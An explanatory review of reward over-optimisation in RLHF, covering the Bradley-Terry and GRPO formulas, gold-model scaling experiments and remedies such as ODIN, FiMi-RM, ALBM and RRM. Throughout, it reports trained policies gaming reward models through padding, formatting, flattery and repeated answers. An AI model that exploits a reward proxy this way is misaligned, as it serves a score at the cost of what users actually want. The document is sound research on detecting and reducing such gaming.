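# Reward-model debiasing and penalised advantage rules against reward over-optimisation: what the evidence shows

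## How reward models are over-optimised and where a correction can act

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

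The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality people want. Reward over-optimisation means training past the point where the score still rises but true quality stalls or falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. Many of the reward-model errors that a policy exploits are simple. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies verbosity, flattery, politeness and formatting as surface features that raise scores and are easier to produce than better reasoning. Such a feature is an artefact when it raises the score without raising quality.

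Researchers have tried two broad kinds of remedy. Debiasing changes the reward model, its data or its scores so that the scores depend less on an artefact. Penalised advantage rules keep the scores unchanged but alter how training converts them into updates.

### From pairs of responses to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

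P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs in the data, where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected:

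Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen response three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 when the scores are reversed, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets badly wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. This let OpenAI's InstructGPT team, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shift the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A constant error is therefore harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that the harm an error does depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

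The loss also contains no information about why a response was chosen. If the chosen responses in the data tend to be longer, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, even if length was not the reason for the choice.

### From a score to a training update

In the standard setup the policy π maximises the following quantity:

Objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates y in reply to x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A response that is twenty times more likely under the policy than under π₀ contributes log 20, or about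 3 units (nats). The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit.

The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on responses close to the starting model's, and its scores are most reliable for such responses. The InstructGPT team added it specifically to limit over-optimisation, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026. The case for the penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of reasoning models, sets β to zero on the ground that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model.

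An update also needs the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition A = Q − V, where Q is the expected reward after a particular choice and V is the average reward from the same starting point. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates V with a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy.

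GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of G responses, or attempts, at the same prompt and compares them with one another. Attempt i, with score rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation (std) run over the group's G scores. Every token of the attempt receives the same value. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drops the division:

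Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives prompts unequal weight. If a reward is right-or-wrong and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 99%. Dividing by it doubles the advantages on the first prompt and multiplies those on the second by about ten. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with very large groups maximises 2 arcsin √p, while Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p.

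With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also amplifies artefacts. Suppose four attempts are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.1 points higher because it has a bulleted summary. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would for a lead of ten points. So when attempts hardly differ in quality, even a trivial bias produces a full-sized update.

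### A worked example with four attempts

Suppose the policy makes four attempts, A to D, at one prompt, and they deserve scores of 2, 4, 5 and 1. Attempt D, the worst, contains an artefact that adds six points to its score. The table shows each attempt's advantage before division by the standard deviation, with the divided value in brackets.

| Attempt | Score on merit | Advantage on merit | Actual score | Actual advantage |
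|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 (−0.63) | 2 | −2.5 (−1.39) |
| B | 4 | +1 (+0.63) | 4 | −0.5 (−0.28) |
| C | 5 | +2 (+1.26) | 5 | +0.5 (+0.28) |
| D | 1 | −2 (−1.26) | 7 | +2.5 (+1.39) |
| Group mean | 3 | | 4.5 | |

The policy now learns to write more responses like D, but the extra six points also raise the group mean from 3 to 4.5. Attempt B, an accurately scored response that was above the old mean, is below the new one. Its advantage falls from +1 to −0.5, so training makes a good response less likely. The advantage of C, the best of the four, shrinks to a quarter of what it was before dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. If all four attempts had the artefact, the mean would also rise by six and no advantage would change, so an artefact does damage when only some of the attempts have it.

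### The gold-model experiment

The standard way to measure over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracing a curve of true quality takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford, so the paper replaces the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and held back the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used to train the policy.

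They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-N sampling. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in an experiment on the penalty. For best-of-N, they sampled N responses from the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Best-of-N shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for N = 1,000.

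Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) for the gain in gold score. Two simple curves fitted the data:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the early rate of gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain; each method has its own values. The gain from best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The form of the best-of-N curve was chosen on data up to N = 1,000 and still held when tested up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope at the origin and probably fails near it.

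Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data brought a clear gain, while four passes over the same data brought none. Policy size mattered less than one might guess. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

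The standard KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only halted the policy earlier along the same curve, much as early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward, which leaves room for corrections to the reward itself.

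Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, because the proxy's errors grow as the policy leaves the range of responses the proxy was trained on. In that range longer answers may always have been better, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then a one-point gain in proxy score brings an expected gain in quality of V/(V + W), where V is the variance of quality and W that of the noise. This gain is always positive but smaller than one point, and with equal variances it is half a point.

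One of their samples, from a best-of-N run with a tiny proxy, illustrates this. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked a sentence about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold model also makes mistakes. The design measures how far a proxy departs from a stronger scorer but, as its inventors say, does not measure any gap between that scorer and what people want.

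Later studies have nonetheless kept the design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. Several studies from 2026 use gold models or something similar. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) pairs proxies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter gold model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

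*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to address a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In the paper's idealised model, the achievable gain grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely. If the result is right, collecting more preference data of the same kind reduces over-optimisation only slowly.

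The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a language model that marks answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they had both the training judge and a stronger gold judge mark the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge could not explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The researchers concede that the result could arise if the gold judge's errors changed along with the policy.

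### Where a correction can act

The chain from human judgement to training update offers four places to intervene:

- **Preference data.** Developers can add, remove or rewrite pairs until the artefact no longer predicts which response won.
- **Reward model.** They can change its architecture or its loss so that the score depends less on the artefact.
- **Score.** They can keep the model and edit its output, for instance by subtracting the artefact's estimated contribution or capping high values.
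- **Advantage.** They can let the group comparison run on the raw scores and change the result for suspect attempts.

Correcting the suspect attempt's score also changes the other attempts' advantages, while a correction made after the scores are compared does not. In the example, subtracting six points from D's score returns every advantage, including B's, to its value on merit. Setting D's advantage to zero instead stops the policy from learning from D, but B stays at −0.5 because it is still compared with the inflated mean. In general, without division by the standard deviation, subtracting λ from one score in a group of G lowers that attempt's advantage by λ(1 − 1/G) and raises each of the others by λ/G.

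Normalising rewards can also cancel a change to the score before it affects training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judge models with GRPO and added a bonus for verdicts that did not depend on the order of the two texts. Within any group, the bonus either doubled the reward for every correct verdict or changed none of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling, so the bonus had practically no effect on training.

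"Penalised advantage" refers to a family of rules, not a standard algorithm. If a suspect attempt such as D has an advantage of +2.5, a rule might subtract a fixed amount (subtracting 3 gives −0.5), multiply by a factor below one (halving gives +1.25), reverse the sign (giving −2.5), or cap the advantage (a ceiling of zero gives 0). With halving, the policy still learns the artefact, but more slowly. Each rule also needs a trigger that decides which attempts are suspect, such as an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty or a detector of cheating on coding tasks. Two methods that share a formula may have little in common if their triggers differ.

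### Three tests of a remedy

**Quality under strong optimisation.** A remedy has to maintain quality past the point where an uncorrected run starts to decline, as judged by a scorer not used in training. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor substitute for this test. Raychev and colleagues compared creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator at every size, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. A remedy that merely slows learning can also look good at a fixed step count, just as stopping early would. Yang and colleagues guarded against this when they tested their own remedy, which deletes a random part of the rubric at each training step. With about half the criteria deleted, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average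 gold score late in training on science questions was 57.4%, against 50.4% without the remedy, and its reward on the training task was no lower. Its gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

**Side effects on other features.** Artefacts tend to occur together, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from one may start to exploit a related one. For example, if three rubric criteria express the same demand and each is independently deleted with 50% probability at each step, all three disappear in only one step out of eight on average, and the shortcut still earns reward in the other seven. A test therefore has to include features that the correction did not target. It also has to measure them in the trained policy's own responses, because a fixed set of audit responses may contain few examples of the new behaviour.

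A correction can do harm when the original reward is accurate, because a feature that is an artefact on one prompt can be a merit on another. Some questions, for example, need a long answer. Suppose attempt D had deserved its seven points. The correction that helped B would then take D from +2.5 to −2, and the policy would learn to avoid the best of its four attempts.

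## Taking response length out of the reward model's score

Length is the artefact researchers have studied most. It is hard to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. A correction has to remove the reward for padding but keep the reward for useful detail, and the score alone doesn't separate the two.

### Why reward models favour long answers

People tend to prefer the longer of two answers, though the strength of this preference varies. In the preference data that *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used for testing, the longer response won 66% of the comparisons. The skew is far smaller in the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), with chosen responses averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

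Even a small skew towards longer responses in the preference data can bias a reward model. Suppose the model's only input is which of two responses is longer. If the longer response wins 66% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model scores it about 0.66 points higher, which is log(0.66/0.34). If it wins 52% of the time, the gap is 0.08 points. Either gap can decide the ranking of two responses that are about equally good, and a policy can gain it on every prompt by writing more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew in the data.

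*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. Its reward models' scores correlated with answer length at 0.72 on web questions, 0.67 on dialogue and 0.55 on technical questions. PPO training on the web questions then increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total reward gain on web questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The 2% is rough because few web answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but a second run with a stronger KL penalty still gave only 15%.

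They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On web questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time.

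The obvious fix is to rebalance the data. Singhal and colleagues did this with the web-question pairs, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. This reward model had apparently learned mostly to favour length. On the dialogue data, the correlation was still 0.62 after the same rebalancing.

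Some of the preference for length is legitimate. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models learn length as a stand-in for comprehensiveness because longer answers in the training data tend to be more comprehensive. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", where people usually want detail, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, where a short answer will do. A sensible target is therefore the one in *One Bias After Another* (2026), which requires length to make no difference to reward only when correctness is held fixed. The paper tests this on school mathematics, where a writer can lengthen or shorten a solution without making it wrong. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised them.

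### ODIN: two output heads, one of them thrown away

An ordinary reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its features, and multiplies them by one set of weights to get a score. Chen and colleagues gave the model two sets of weights, W_Q and W_L, acting on the same features. They produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. While the reward model trains, the sum of the two goes into the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

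Ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q + r_L](x, y⁺) − [r_Q + r_L](x, y⁻))

Nothing in this loss determines how the sum divides between the heads, so ODIN adds two terms:

Length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The length loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. Without the absolute value, the quality head could lower the loss by penalising length. The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that the heads use different directions in the feature space. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also minimise this loss, so the researchers normalise the weights.

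The final step is to discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone. During reward-model training, the sum of the two heads' scores has to predict people's choices, including the part that length explains. The length head can supply that part so that the quality head doesn't have to.

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.05 with the length loss alone and to −0.03 with both terms. Accuracy on held-out pairs went from 70.1% to 69.2%, a small drop given how often the longer response is preferred in this data.

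Chen and colleagues report that ODIN picked the winner in 82.4% of the pairs where the longer response had won, but in only 45.4% of those where the shorter one had (up from 39.3% without the correction). So it still got most of the second group wrong, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. This may be because the correlation is calculated across many prompts, so it can be zero overall while the longer of two answers to the same prompt still tends to score higher.

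GPT-4, which judged the trained policies, also favours long answers, so Chen and colleagues ran many configurations and compared the best win score each method reached at a given average length. ODIN scored highest at every length from 210 tokens up, both with PPO and with ReMax, an algorithm that needs no value model. The rival runs were tuned more extensively and could use two other remedies, capping the reward and subtracting a penalty per token during training. The penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length changes as the policy changes, so a fixed penalty soon stops matching it.

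Eight students also compared answers from policies with matched average response lengths, on 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred the answers from policies trained with ODIN. For example, when asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained with PPO and a length penalty used 69 tokens to make the same correction, and most of them were pleasantries.

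This is good evidence that ODIN reduces padding without lowering judged quality. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the researchers evaluated at most three checkpoints per run and had no gold model, so they could not tell whether quality peaked later or fell less.

### FiMi-RM: fitting the curve before removing it

ODIN's length loss measures the linear relation between length and reward, but the true relation may be nonlinear. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.005 points per token leaves a bonus of 0.5 points at 100 tokens, none at 200 and a deficit of 0.5 at 300. Short answers are still over-rewarded, long ones are under-rewarded, and the policy has a new incentive to stop at 100 tokens.

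Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to learn the shape of the relation first. They released their method, FiMi-RM, in 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in 2026. It has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The researchers train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the bias.
2. **Fitting.** A tiny network of about 6,400 parameters receives only the length of a response and outputs a predicted reward r̂. Training maximises |ρ(r, r̂)|, the correlation between the prediction and the reward model's actual score r.
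3. **Removal.** The reward model resumes training on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which now pushes its scores away from anything the small network can predict from length. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so that the fitted curve keeps up with the changing scores.

For a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve showed the score rising almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in places fell slightly. Where the curve bends probably depends on the data, since answers in this dataset are short.

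FiMi-RM evened out the reward model's errors more than ODIN did. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, FiMi-RM raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter response was preferred, compared with 59.5% for ODIN. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8%.

Zhao and colleagues used the reward models mainly for best-of-8 sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the policy trains directly on preference pairs; here, the reward model selected the winning response in each pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, with a statistical correction for GPT-4's length bias.

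| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.25 | 62.91 | 58.56 | 57.35 |
| Linear length penalty | 69.22 | 62.69 | 57.67 | 57.78 |
| ODIN | 71.38 | 63.46 | 58.91 | 57.96 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.59 | 66.68 | 62.17 | 59.47 |

FiMi-RM leads in every column. Its answers were also 15% to 32% shorter than those produced with the uncorrected reward model. Shorter answers do not explain the whole gain, because on a more varied preference dataset, best-of-8 answers shrank by only 2% while the win rate rose from 62.0% to 66.6%.

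Best-of-8 sampling and DPO both put little pressure on the reward model. Best-of-8 moves the output distribution by only about 1.2 nats, and in DPO the reward model judges a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't search for outputs that the reward model overrates. The more demanding test is a GRPO run, in which FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and cut the average answer from 1,285 to 999 characters. That is the largest gain in the paper, but it comes from a single comparison with the uncorrected reward model at the end of training, which didn't include ODIN or a linear penalty.

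How much does the curve itself contribute? Perhaps not much. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, best-of-8 with Qwen2.5 still reached 71.67%, within a point of the full method. The line also did better than three of the curved alternatives they tried, including a polynomial that scored 67.11%, below the uncorrected model. A correlation doesn't change when one of its variables is rescaled or shifted, so the straight-line version simply penalises correlation with length, as ODIN's quality head does. It is no surprise that it lands close to ODIN's 71.38%. Most of the improvement seems to come from decorrelating the score from length at all, and the evidence that the bend matters rests on small differences. (A later method, DIR, extends this kind of training to surface features other than length.)

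### When zero correlation removes too much

ODIN and FiMi-RM both push a correlation towards zero, which is the right target only if true quality has no relation to length. Suppose that, on average, each extra 100 tokens goes with 0.5 points of real quality, and the reward model adds an unearned 0.3 points on top. Its score then rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens, and a correction must subtract all 0.8 to bring the correlation to zero. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.3 points too high relative to the other before the correction and 0.5 points too low after it.

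FiMi-RM's more flexible curve has the same problem. The small network's only input is length, so it fits the whole relation between length and score, including the part that reflects better content. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be independent of length, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

Bu and colleagues responded with adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), which puts some of the length reward back. It keeps ODIN's quality and length heads and adds a third, the prompt analyser, which sees only the prompt and outputs a weight g(x). The reward is then

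r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y)

The weight should be large for a question that calls for detail and small for a factual query. The model learns this weight from the same preference pairs as everything else, without any labels on the prompts.

On web questions, with a Vicuna reward model, ODIN's correction lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%, a much larger drop than on OpenAssistant, while ALBM reached 63.2%. Bu and colleagues attribute ODIN's loss to "length-sensitive" data, on which its failure rate rose from 19% to 45%, compared with 30% for ALBM. But they count a pair as length-sensitive whenever the chosen response was the longer one, even if the question didn't need a long answer. Any method that reduces the preference for length will fail more often on such pairs, so the drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection.

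A separate check tests more directly whether ALBM adapts. Using posts from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice, the researchers lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM was more sensitive to length on forums where people's ratings correlated more strongly with length, while ODIN's sensitivity stayed low on all four.

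The policies trained with PPO show the same pattern. The starting model wrote 198 tokens on average, and training raised this to 261 with the uncorrected reward model, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. The policy trained on rebalanced data wrote 125. GPT-4o compared each corrected policy's answers with those of the policy from the uncorrected reward model. ALBM won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and rebalancing won 25% and lost 45%. Part of ALBM's lead over ODIN could come from the judge's length bias, because ALBM's answers were longer and the researchers describe no correction for that bias.

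The accuracy gain also mostly disappeared in four further checks with other datasets and base models. ALBM usually beat the other corrections, but it beat the uncorrected reward model in only one check. With Llama 3, for instance, it scored 63.3% against the uncorrected model's 64.5%. Restoring the length reward also lets the policy raise its score again by writing longer responses on any prompt where the analyser sets the weight too high.

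### Turning up the correction during training

The prompt analyser gives only a guess at how much length is worth. Mathematics allows a direct estimate, because a program can check the answers and so provide an independent measure of quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using PPO and such a checker. PPO also trains a value model, or critic, to predict whether an attempt will be correct. The researchers then froze the critic and used its prediction as the reward, without the checker.

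This reward comes from checked answers instead of human preferences, and the critic is biased towards short attempts rather than long ones. Part of that bias is justified, since accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth of attempts to 14% among those that reached the length limit. But even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. In an early run, a policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and lost 17 points of accuracy.

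To isolate the bias, Li and colleagues sorted attempts by length and measured how the score changed with length, separately for correct and incorrect attempts. They averaged the two trends into a curve b(length) and subtracted it from the score. In principle, this avoids the overcorrection described above because it preserves the score gap between correct and incorrect attempts.

They then ran four policies that applied different amounts of the curve: none, the part up to 2,828 tokens, the part up to 3,558 tokens, or all of it. The correction stayed constant beyond the cut-off. They expressed the strength of each correction as the spread it created among attempts at one problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect attempts. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting model scored 21.2%.

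| Debiasing strength | Training steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −4.1 points |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% | +0.9 points |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% | −1.6 points |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% | −5.0 points |

Without a correction, the policy exploited the critic's bias toward short answers, and under the full correction it exploited the correction by writing longer ones. Linear interpolation between the two middle runs suggests that answer length would stay stable at a correction strength of about 20%, well below the full correction indicated by the calibration data.

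The full curve overshot because its correction was large and a single curve cannot match the critic's length penalty everywhere. It subtracted 0.108 from the shortest attempts' scores and added 0.129 to the longest attempts' scores, a difference of 0.24. The average gap between a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem was only 0.256, so wherever the critic penalised length less than the curve assumed, a policy could gain almost as much by writing more as by getting the answer right. After a similar correction on the calibration data, longer attempts still scored lower among the correct ones (a correlation of −0.26) but higher among the incorrect ones (+0.22).

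The policy's output also moved away from the data used to fit the curve. By the end of the run with full correction, 97% of attempts hit the length limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. Neither the critic nor the correction had been fitted to text like that. Li and colleagues found that the number of restatements tracked the loss of accuracy much more closely than length did.

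Only the run at 16% finished with higher accuracy than the starting model, and its margin of 0.9 points means little because the four runs' first evaluations already ranged from 20.0% to 24.2%. The runs also stopped at different points, so their final scores reflect different amounts of training. The rise and fall of the strongest correction is harder to dismiss. Its peak of 29.2% was the highest in the study, above the 25.0% that PPO reached with the real checker, yet it ended lowest of all. If it had been tested only at step 110, it would have looked like the best correction.

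Using the full correction with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, instead of PPO's did not help. Accuracy peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%, and responses hit the length limit sooner. The correction differs between attempts in a group, so subtracting the group mean does not cancel it, and dividing by the standard deviation increases its share of the advantage.

Adding a threshold did stop the drift. Li and colleagues subtracted the length curve, then gave an attempt a reward of 1 if the result exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further earned nothing. In three runs of more than 300 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value, although the length correction was stronger than in any of the four runs above. Accuracy no longer reached the high peak, however. It averaged 22.1% over the last ten evaluations, about the same as the 22.5% from PPO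 with the real checker. The length correction was still necessary, because with the threshold alone, responses shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy drifted down by 4 points.

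## Training reward models to ignore style and other surface features

Length is easy to count, but other artefacts are harder to list in advance. They include bold text, bullet points, stock openings, and agreement with the user's existing beliefs. RRM tries to remove them by changing the preference data, DIR by changing the training loss, and HARVE by editing the output layer of a finished reward model.

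### RRM: answers to the wrong question

In ordinary preference data, both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the preferred one without using the prompt. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added training pairs for which this shortcut fails. For each prompt, they borrowed the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts, picked at random. They labelled an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied.

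Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", with a chosen answer in bold (Canberra) and a rejected one in plain text (Sydney). Another prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and its chosen answer is also bold (eight minutes) and its rejected answer plain (one minute). For the Australian prompt, the data now includes these pairs:

| Pair | Label | Does bold text predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
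| Canberra (bold), Sydney (plain) | Canberra wins | Yes |
| Canberra (bold), eight minutes (bold) | Canberra wins | No, both are bold |
| Sydney (plain), eight minutes (bold) | Sydney wins | No, the bold answer loses |
| Eight minutes (bold), one minute (plain) | Tie | No |

Each original pair yields 14 new ones when answers can be borrowed from two other prompts, and six of the new pairs are ties. If every chosen answer in the original data is bold and every rejected one is plain, bold text predicts the winner in every original pair. In the enlarged set, which includes the originals, nine of every 15 pairs have bold text on one side only. The bold answer wins three of those nine, loses two and ties four. Counting a tie as half a win, the bold answer's success rate falls from 100% to 56%.

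RRM rests on the causal assumption that a preference label should depend only on how well an answer serves the prompt, not on features unrelated to the prompt. Researchers therefore don't have to identify those features in advance. But some qualities are good whatever the prompt. If two answers are borrowed from other prompts, RRM labels them a tie even when one is dangerous and the other harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering the new pairs with a separate safety model. Borrowed answers probably also do little to stop the reward model from rewarding agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, because that agreement does depend on the prompt.

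Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which reads both answers and outputs the probability that the first is better. Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the researchers ran the ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept the pairs where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million new pairs, roughly a third of that half.

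Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs with a known better answer, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers then used the reward models to select answers and to train policies with DPO, and compared the results with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

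| Reward model and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best-of-8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best-of-8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
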